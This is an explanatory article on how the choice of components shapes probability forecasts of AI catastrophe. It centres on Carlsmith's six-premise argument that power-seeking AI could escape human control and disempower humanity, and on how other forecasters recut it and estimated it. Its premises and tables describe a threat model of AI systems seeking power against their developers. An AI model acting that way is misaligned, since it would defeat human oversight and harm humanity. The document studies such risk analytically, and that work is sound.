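# How the choice of components shapes forecasts of AI risk

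## What is a decomposed forecast, and why should the choice of components not matter?

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely it is that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters cannot count how often it occurs and rely on judgment instead. Some estimate the probability of catastrophe directly. Others split the question into parts, estimate a probability for each and combine them using the rules of probability. Howard Raiffa, an early theorist of decision-making, called this splitting "the spirit of decision analysis" in 1968 (quoted in MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994, *Judgmental Decomposition*).

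A *direct estimate* is a single probability for the whole question, made without splitting it into components. An AI researcher gives one by answering "5%" when a survey asks about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares direct estimates from 1,321 AI researchers with those from language models. The researchers' median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers clustered around 10%. The researchers' answers alone don't show why they differ so widely. Someone at 2% and someone at 60% may disagree about how fast AI will improve, how well developers can control it, or both.

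A *decomposition*, or *cut*, splits one forecasting question into parts, called *components*. The forecaster estimates a probability for each component and then combines them. For example, "Will AI take control from humanity this century?" might become "Will anyone build a system capable of it?" and "Would such a system do it?" The second component assumes that the system exists, so its probability is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. A person might think such a system would be 30% likely to seize control if somebody built it, and still think a seizure of control unlikely overall because they doubt that anybody will build one.

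Forecasters combine components in two basic patterns. In a *chain model*, also called conjunctive, every step must happen for the outcome to happen, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, someone builds a powerful system, the system seeks power, and nobody stops it. The best-known chain model of AI risk is the six-premise argument in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* In a *route model*, also called disjunctive, the forecaster lists several ways the outcome could happen, any one of which is enough. For example, AI systems might gain control through a sudden attack on computer networks, or through a slow handover of decisions that nobody reverses. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), explains that a chain can never be more probable than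 its least likely step, and a set of routes can never be less probable than its most likely route.

The same page calls both patterns simplifications, since a disaster might follow if A and B both happen, or if C happens alone. A single stage of a chain can also contain several routes, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) allows in its risk models. The same body of risk can fit either pattern. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* treats the danger from any one project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) as a chain, because several things must go wrong in that project. The danger from all such projects over time looks like a list of routes, because a failure in any one of them would be enough.

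No list of routes is complete, so a forecaster can add a *residual branch*, which is the probability that the outcome happens in some way the decomposition does not list. A forecaster who gives 4% to takeover by cyberattack and 3% to takeover by gradual handover might add 2% for takeover by some means that nobody has described yet. Leaving the branch out amounts to setting it at zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which divides AI catastrophe into two broad routes, allows a term to be omitted only on the explicit assumption that its probability is zero. Some chains include a similar allowance as an extra factor. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) multiplies several factors to get the probability that a risky decision ends in a loss of human control, and includes a "catch all" factor for whatever the decomposition left out. A residual branch can only raise the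 total, whereas an extra factor in a chain can only lower it, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The extra factor can therefore account for an obstacle the forecaster forgot, but not for a forgotten route.

### The chain rule and the law of total probability

The *chain rule* governs chain models. For three events X, Y and Z it reads:

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X). Substituting that definition into the right-hand side gives

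P(X) × [P(X and Y) / P(X)] × [P(X and Y and Z) / P(X and Y)]

and each denominator cancels the term before it, until only P(X and Y and Z) remains. The cancellation works just as well if the forecaster starts with Z and finishes with X.

The rule gives an exact product when each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, even if the steps are not independent. Errors arise when a forecaster estimates a later step as if the earlier ones were still in doubt, and then multiplies. Independence is convenient because a forecaster can consider each component without thinking about the others, though some working definitions suggest it is required. For example, a prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) instructs a language model to break a forecasting question into independent or "semi-independent" factual components that together determine the answer.

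The *law of total probability* governs cuts by cases. If the cases H₁ to Hₙ exclude one another and between them cover every possibility, then for any outcome C:

P(C) = P(C | H₁) × P(H₁) + … + P(C | Hₙ) × P(Hₙ)

A forecast that is split into separate cases is an average of the outcome's probability in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. For example, a forecaster could estimate the risk from AI with and without a treaty that limits AI development, then weight the two estimates by the chance that each situation occurs. A forecast that adds up the probabilities of different routes to the outcome must correct for any overlap, because simple addition counts it twice. If one route has a probability of 30%, another has 20%, and both happen together with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 40%.

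### One set of beliefs, several cuts

Suppose a forecaster considers three events. B is that someone builds a powerful AI system. M is that the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. F is that the developers' safeguards would fail if the system tried to get around them. F is worded hypothetically so that it also applies to a well-behaved system, just as a lock can be weak even if nobody tries the door. The catastrophe happens if all three hold.

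The forecaster believes that P(B) = 0.5 and P(M | B) = 0.4. The forecaster also believes that the safeguards would fail with probability 0.5 if the system is misaligned and 0.25 if it is not, perhaps because teams that get a system's goals right also tend to build better safeguards. Taking the events in the order B, M, F, the forecaster multiplies 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 and gets 0.10.

The order B, F, M requires the probability that the safeguards would fail, given only that the system exists. By the law of total probability, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. It also requires the probability of misalignment given that the safeguards would fail, which is 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.571. The product 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.571 is again 0.10.

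A forecaster's beliefs can be represented as 1,000 equally likely futures. Someone builds the system in 500 of them, and it is misaligned in 200 of those. The safeguards would fail in 100 of the 200 misaligned futures and 75 of the other 300, or 175 in total. The order in which the forecaster asks about the three events doesn't matter, because the same 100 futures contain all of them.

The components' probabilities do change with their order. Misalignment has a probability of 0.4 when it comes second and 0.571 when it comes third, because by then the forecaster has assumed that the safeguards are weak, and weak safeguards are more common where systems are misaligned. Someone who saw only the 0.571 might think this forecaster more pessimistic about alignment than someone who saw only the 0.4 would, although both figures come from the same beliefs. The table adds three more decompositions that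 fit those beliefs, with illustrative numbers for when the system arrives and for the treaty.

| Cut | Components | Total |
|---|---|---|
| B, then M, then F | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| B, then F, then M | 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.571 | 0.10 |
| B, then M and F as one step | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Two routes: system arrives before 2040, or later | 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Two cases: treaty, or no treaty | 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.12 | 0.10 |

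Practical risk models rely on this freedom to choose how a forecast is decomposed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the success probabilities of the tactics in a cyberattack, and notes that the factors need not follow the order in which an attacker would carry out the tactics.

*Coherence* guarantees that different decompositions give the same forecast. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, call a set of probabilities coherent only if it is compatible with the axioms of probability. Their example is the chance of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years. An analyst could compute it from the probability of an oil embargo and the probabilities of a crisis with and without one, or do the same with a breakthrough in solar energy. They compare this choice to surveying,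 where the distance between two points can be calculated from sightings on any third point, and geometry requires the result to be the same whichever third point is used.

A coherent forecast can still be wrong. A forecaster who gets 0.10 from every decomposition may be badly wrong about how hard alignment is, and will then be wrong by the same amount in every decomposition. Lindley and his co-authors therefore distinguish coherence from calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives rain "two chances in three", it rains about two times in three. We can check coherence using only the forecaster's own numbers, but checking calibration requires a run of outcomes, which is impossible to get for AI catastrophe.

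### Why forecasters decompose anyway

Decomposing a forecast can help only people whose judgments are not perfectly coherent, because a coherent person would get the same answer from every decomposition. Brown and Lindley (1978) conclude in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* that a perfectly coherent person would reach by direct judgment whatever any legitimate analysis could deliver, and so would have no use for decision analysis.

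Decomposition is appealing partly because smaller questions are easier. MacGregor and Armstrong imagine asking people to estimate the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most would say they had no idea, but would readily agree that the figure lies between 1,000 and 100 million. Splitting the problem can help people use knowledge they didn't realize they had. However, MacGregor and Armstrong say that the whole question should be hard to estimate, and that the errors in the parts should be proportionally smaller than the error in the whole and should not strongly tend in the same direction. For example, multiplying two factors that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 44% too high.

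AI risk clearly meets the first of these conditions. The third is more doubtful, since a person who overestimates the pace of AI progress will probably overestimate both the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system and the chance that the system defeats its safeguards.

Splitting a forecast also lets a forecaster use evidence that has no direct bearing on the whole. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, but there are data on how often companies release products with known faults and how often intruders defeat security systems. A *reference class* is the set of past cases in which a forecaster counts how often an outcome occurred, to estimate its probability in a new case. Using his own life expectancy as an example, Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant to choosing the class without appealing to probabilities. A *precedent*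 is a past case that a forecaster treats as evidence about a component, as a nuclear accident might be for the component "safeguards fail".

Finally, components show where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 2% and 60% can compare their figures for each step and find where they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has tried to locate such differences for AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a project that brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. For *Conditional trees*, the institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three highly skilled generalist forecasters to find nearer-term questions whose answers would shift a forecast of AI catastrophe. They report initial evidence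 that structured interviews yield more informative questions than the usual methods.

### Where the guarantee fails

Real forecasters are not coherent, even when they are experts in probability. Lindley and his co-authors report the probabilities that one of them gave for the possible causes of another's death: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for unnatural causes. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. In another of their examples, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to rain tomorrow, 0.8 to rain the day after if it rains tomorrow, and 0.2 to rain on both days. By the chain rule, the last probability should be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

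In the AI example, the order of the steps can then easily affect the total. Suppose the forecaster takes the events in the order B, F, M but keeps the earlier figure of 0.4 for misalignment, forgetting that weak safeguards should raise it to 0.571. The product is 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.07, so the estimated risk drops from 10% to 7% even though the forecaster's opinions about AI haven't changed.

A quantity can always be decomposed in many ways, and these can lead to different decisions. Brown and Lindley describe an American defence official who needed to know how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe in November 1977. He could start from the number of Soviet installations, update a thorough study from March 1976 for growth since then, or scale up a reliable count for one sector of Poland. These methods gave quite different probability distributions and implied quite different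 defence decisions. Brown and Lindley ask which he should have used, how he could have justified it, and why, if one was as good as another, he should not simply have estimated the number directly. Forecasters must also choose how finely to decompose a quantity. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how the number of cases in a weighted average affects the precision of the forecast.

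Forecasters of AI risk seldom defend these choices at length. Carlsmith, for example, says that his six premises divide his main uncertainties into chunks that feel roughly right to him. A choice that affects the result but that the forecaster neither reports nor justifies is a *hidden degree of freedom*, similar to what psychologists call researcher degrees of freedom in analyzing experiments. The forecaster who arrived at 7% could publish all three component figures with a careful argument for each, and readers still could not tell that the other order would have produced 10%.

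## How far have estimates of AI takeover moved when the question was cut differently?

The best-documented answers concern Joseph Carlsmith's report, because other forecasters have given their own probabilities for its components and several have proposed different components. Carlsmith wrote it as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He asked how likely it is that AI systems will seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

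### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls *APS systems* (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a reasonably accurate model of what it would gain by holding power over people. The argument has six premises about such systems, each conditional on all the premises before it.

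| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
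| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40%, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, lower the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, since developers can limit its capabilities, monitor it and select against power-seeking during training. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that the world might still bring the problem under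 control after that much damage.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. When he gave the premises low and high probabilities, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also treats his estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For instance, developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

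In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note has no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which of them changed. Small increases in five premises would be enough, since raising timelines and high-impact failures to 75%, incentives to 92%, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 46% gives 10.4%. Doubling alignment difficulty alone, to 80%, would also be enough, giving 10.3%.

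### Carlsmith recuts his own argument

Carlsmith worried that the number of premises might affect the answer. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise lowers the product of the probabilities. He therefore added an appendix that restates the argument in three other ways.

The shortest restatement has three premises: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%.

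The probability of alignment difficulty drops from 40% to 35% because the three-premise version no longer assumes strong incentives, and he thinks developers would be harder to tempt into deploying a dubious system without them. He gives strong incentives an 80% chance, and alignment difficulty a 40% chance if they exist, which contributes 32 percentage points to the total. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, which implies a 15% chance of alignment difficulty in those cases.

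The other two restatements use positive wording. One negates the three premises: APS systems won't be feasible (35%), aligned ones won't be much harder to build (65%), and misaligned ones won't disempower humanity (80%). The other negates all six premises. Humanity is safe if any one of the six obstacles holds, so their contributions are added. Unfeasible technology contributes 35 points, weak incentives 13, manageable alignment 31, the absence of high-impact failures 7, containment of the damage 8, and the possibility that disempowerment isn't catastrophic 0.3, for a total of about 95%.

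Each figure in the positive versions is 100% minus the matching figure in a negative version, so the two totals must add up to 100%. The positive versions are still useful as a check on wording. Carlsmith later explained that he wrote them because people may think it virtuous to be sceptical, and so give low probabilities to any claim they are shown. A reader who accepts a 40% chance that alignment is much harder can ask whether a 60% chance that it isn't sounds equally reasonable.

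The three-premise version needs new estimates, so it could have given a different result from the six-premise one. But Carlsmith tried to make his numbers consistent across all the versions, and says he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The agreement between the versions is therefore weak evidence that how the question is divided doesn't affect the estimate. It shows only that some plausible-looking numbers for three premises multiply to about 5%.

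The two totals still don't quite agree. Any catastrophe that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, and the three allow a few more, such as a catastrophe without strong incentives. The three-premise total should therefore be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six premises. Carlsmith would probably attribute this to rounding, since he regards small differences as noise. Raising the last of the three premises from 20% to 25% would resolve the conflict by bringing the three-premise total to 5.7%.

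### Soares makes survival the chain

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, started from Carlsmith's three premises and reached a very different total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gave 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty and 95% for catastrophic disempowerment, which multiply to 77%. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected. He suspected that 77% was too low, partly because catastrophe could come in ways the three premises leave out.

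He then assigned his own probabilities to the six premises, expecting the longer chain to give a lower total. His estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Dividing the question differently lowered his estimate of the same risk by eight points within a few pages.

The six premises exclude some catastrophes that the three include, which can justify a lower total but doesn't explain Soares's numbers. He gave alignment difficulty 95% in the short chain and 90% in the long one. The two should have matched, because he gave incentives 100%, and assuming something already certain doesn't change other probabilities. He also gave catastrophic disempowerment 95% as one step, but about 90% when he split it into high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. Soares estimated off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, so each discrepancy is about as large as his rounding.

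Soares mainly objected that Carlsmith broke catastrophe, rather than survival, into a chain of conditions. Catastrophe then requires six things to go wrong, so a forecaster who gives each a moderate probability ends up with a low risk. Rewording the premises positively, as Carlsmith did, doesn't help, because a single obstacle to catastrophe is still enough for survival. Soares calls this error the multi-stage fallacy, also known as the multiple-stage fallacy. He proposed asking instead what survival requires. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which would put survival at 22.5% and catastrophe at 77.5%. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

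Carlsmith replied that the estimate depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and an only moderately competent research community might solve an easy alignment problem. If humanity survived in a fifth of the futures where at least one condition was missing, its chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 38%. The probability that all three conditions hold is therefore a lower bound on the chance of survival, just as the probability that Carlsmith's six premises hold is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe. Both bounds could be right, which would put the risk between 5% and 77.5%. Most of the disagreement would then be about futures that neither the conditions nor the premises cover.

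Carlsmith also disagreed that every argument should get both treatments. He thinks some predictions are chains of steps whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. A good formulation, he thinks, should have as many steps as the argument needs and should make any common cause behind several steps a separate premise. He suggested estimating the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070 and the probability that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows. This would replace several correlated premises with one question about whose general picture of AI is correct.

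### Lifland and Larsen start from the good outcome

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, shared Soares's worry. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He argued that forecasters should ask how humanity might reach a lasting safe state, in which the chance that anyone builds a misaligned APS system is close to zero. One intermediate position might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, while less dangerous AI systems are used to police new projects and researchers work on alignment.

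Lifland thinks that asking about catastrophe leads forecasters to consider whether some particular system would take over, while asking about a safe state leads them to consider everyone who could deploy such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of never deploying a dangerous system, the chance that all ten refrained would be only about 60%. Lifland argues that in a world with many developers, very high probabilities for some premises may be justified, but forecasters avoid them because such numbers feel overconfident.

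Carlsmith answered that aiming for a nearly ideal outcome would make the question too broad, because a forecaster would also have to estimate the chances that people misuse aligned AI, that the future turns out mediocre without an obvious catastrophe, and that a disaster unrelated to AI happens first. He accepted that the world needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland agreed that disasters unrelated to AI were out of scope, but replied that a state stable enough to prevent catastrophe differs from an ideal one and that forecasters could study it separately.

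The two questions also treat the year 2070 differently. Carlsmith's 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe includes 35 percentage points for futures in which nobody can build APS systems yet. Humanity is alive and in charge in those futures, but it hasn't reached Lifland's safe state, because the dangerous period still lies ahead. Lifland gave no probabilities for his own breakdown. For Carlsmith's six premises he gave 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those that don't fit the premises.

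Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, objected to the groups of outcomes that the six premises create. He said they didn't feel "reality carving" because the failure of one premise doesn't produce a good future. For example, he found it hard to imagine a world without incentives to build APS systems, given how much people want money, status and scientific discovery, and even then somebody might build one for personal reasons. Alignment might also be cheap, but the companies that pay its small extra cost might gradually lose out to those that don't.

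His other examples, a dictatorship that relies on well-aligned AI and a world that locks in today's values by mistake, concern a different question. Both would be disasters, but Carlsmith deliberately left out scenarios that don't centre on AI systems seeking power. Adding them raises the total by widening the definition of the outcome, which doesn't show how best to divide the original question. The case where alignment is easy is closer to a gap in the premises. Carlsmith had told Soares that his own chain of premises might miss catastrophes in which alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway", though he doubted that such cases made up half of the risk. Larsen preferred a tree in which success, like catastrophe, requires several things to happen, but he didn't put numbers on it.

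### Twelve reviewers on the same premises

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave estimates alongside their written comments. They included the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda. Most used Carlsmith's six premises, so we can compare the estimates of people who divided the question in the same way. The table orders reviewers by their stated total and lists the product of their six figures separately, because the two may differ.

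| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
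| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
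| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Even without Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, the stated totals range from 0.4% to more than 77%. The way the question was divided can't explain this spread, because nearly everyone divided it the same way, but it does help show which components the forecasters disagreed on. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. His total is a tenth of Carlsmith's because he expected APS systems to take longer, thought society could correct failures fairly easily, and thought uncorrected systems might have values only slightly different from ours. Lifland's total is about six times Carlsmith's, mostly because he gave alignment difficulty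 nearly twice the probability and disempowerment exactly twice.

Reviewers can also reach the same total for different reasons. The first anonymous reviewer and Wallace both ended at 2%. The anonymous reviewer was nearly certain that somebody would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thought that accidents and feedback would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. Wallace put the chance of being able to build them by then at only 10%, but the chance of high-impact failures, given the earlier steps, at 95%. He suspected that building APS systems would require understanding their goals.

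In Kokotajlo's row, the six figures multiply to 44%, but he stated a total of 65%. He was worried about the multi-stage fallacy and argued that forecasters should defer at least a little to the pessimists. Some of the extra 21 points may represent catastrophes outside the six premises, and some may be a correction to the multiplied figure, but we can't tell how much belongs to each from the two totals alone.

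### The superforecasters' premises and their direct answers

Good Judgment Inc. gathered estimates from a larger group, under a $231,000 contract that Open Philanthropy recommended. It runs panels of *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy asked the panel to review Carlsmith's report, forecast his premises, and estimate when AGI would arrive and how likely AGI was to end humanity or permanently curtail its potential.

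Twenty-one superforecasters, some with expertise in AI, wrote reviews and made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters also contributed, and could update their answers in a final round in May 2023. The table compares the medians from that round with Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
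|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the remaining three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They expected people to build systems that are hard to align, but expected society to cope with them. Their median for the last premise was also far lower than his, although Carlsmith regards that premise as mostly a question of ethics.

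The product of the forecasters' medians for each step is 0.2%, but the median of their stated totals is 1%. This gap doesn't prove any of them was incoherent, because the median of products can differ from the product of medians. Suppose three forecasters estimate a two-step chain. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the last gives 10% and 10%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, even though every forecaster is coherent.

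The superforecasters' answers to the separate AGI questions implied a higher risk. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%. If AGI arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, which is over twice the 1% they gave for the six premises together and about twelve times the product of their medians for the individual premises.

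These answers can be reconciled, with some effort. The 1% covers catastrophes up to 2070 and requires every premise to hold. The 2.4% covers another 130 years and any way of losing control, but leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. Both could be right if most of the danger lay after 2070 or outside the six premises. Definitions also complicate the comparison. The panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%, and Carlsmith wondered whether the two definitions differed enough to justify that gap. One AI expert on the panel gave two different forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness". So the superforecasters don't clearly contradict themselves, but a reader who saw only the 0.2% or only the 2.4% would get a different idea of how worried they were.

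Carlsmith wrote in response that the project had changed his views somewhat, but not heavily. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and the reviewers' written arguments had mostly not persuaded him. He didn't give a new overall estimate, so his latest one here is still the "more than 10%" of May 2022.

### Samotsvety's direct estimates

Samotsvety is a forecasting group, co-founded by Lifland, whose members have strong records on public forecasting sites. Eleven of them estimated the chance of a takeover directly. They gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before APS systems, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. They gave a 38% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, with answers from 4% to 98%.

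Lifland combined the answers by removing the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, and very high and very low answers influence it more than they would a median.

The fairest comparison for Samotsvety's estimate is the superforecasters' answer about AGI, because both groups estimated a whole outcome and assumed AGI by 2070. Samotsvety said 38% and the superforecasters said 6%. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since Samotsvety included any existential catastrophe caused by AI and set no end date. The choice of forecasters also matters. Some Samotsvety members had joined through social connections, and the group leaned towards the effective altruism movement,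 in which worry about AI is common. Five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining gave a combined figure of 23% for the same question.

These estimates were not entirely independent of Carlsmith's way of dividing the question, since most of the members had read at least part of his report and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism, but found that almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070.

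### How much of the difference comes from the cut?

To isolate the effect of the cut, we need two estimates from the same person or group. The table collects them.

| Forecaster | Product of the six premises | Other estimate | What the other estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% | Product of his three premises |
| Soares | 69% | 77% | Product of his three premises |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | His stated total |
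| Lifland | 30% | 35–40% | Any existential catastrophe involving AI |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% (medians) | 1% | Median stated total |

Only Carlsmith and Soares estimated the chance of AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities in both the three-premise and the six-premise chain. Their estimates are 72 percentage points apart with three premises and 64 apart with six. Soares's estimate differs by eight points between the two versions and Carlsmith's by half a point, so nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from their beliefs about AI.

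The same holds among the reviewers. Comparing odds puts changes near 0% and near 50% on the same scale. By this measure, Kokotajlo has the largest gap between his stated total and the product of his premise probabilities, with the total's odds about 2.4 times the product's. The odds of his product are about 190 times those of Ben Garfinkel's for the same premises. Carlsmith's own estimate varied by a factor of ten with his mood, more than it changed with any of his recuts.

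The superforecasters are the exception, with estimates that differ by a factor of five or more depending on how they answered. That gap is large enough to matter when deciding how seriously to take the risk. Part of it comes from taking the median estimate for each premise, and removing that part would require each forecaster's own figures.

This evidence probably understates the effect of the cut. Carlsmith and Soares each knew their first total when they estimated the second. The two cuts they compared are also similar, because the three-premise version mostly merges steps of the six-premise one. Lifland's and Larsen's proposals depart much further from the original chain, but neither came with numbers. Two people may also read the same premise differently, so some apparent disagreement about AI may be disagreement about wording. Soares, for example, used his own idea of a dangerous AI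 system in place of Carlsmith's definition. None of these projects assigned forecasters to different cuts at random.

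## Why do chains of steps push a forecast down and lists of routes push it up?

Four of the five forecasters and groups who estimated the risk in two ways got a lower figure by multiplying their probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises than by their other method. The best-known example of a chain of steps giving a suspiciously low forecast is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all among the candidates, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives just under 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

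One surprise doesn't refute a forecast, since events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty tries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in 2015 but objected to what Silver's figures implied about the later stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, gave him about 75%, which requires an average of about 87% for each remaining stage.

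Silver's own estimates were higher than his chain implied even earlier. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver gave Trump a 12% or 13% chance in early January, before anyone had voted. Trump had passed two of the six stages by then, and a 50% chance at each of the other four would have given him 6.25%.

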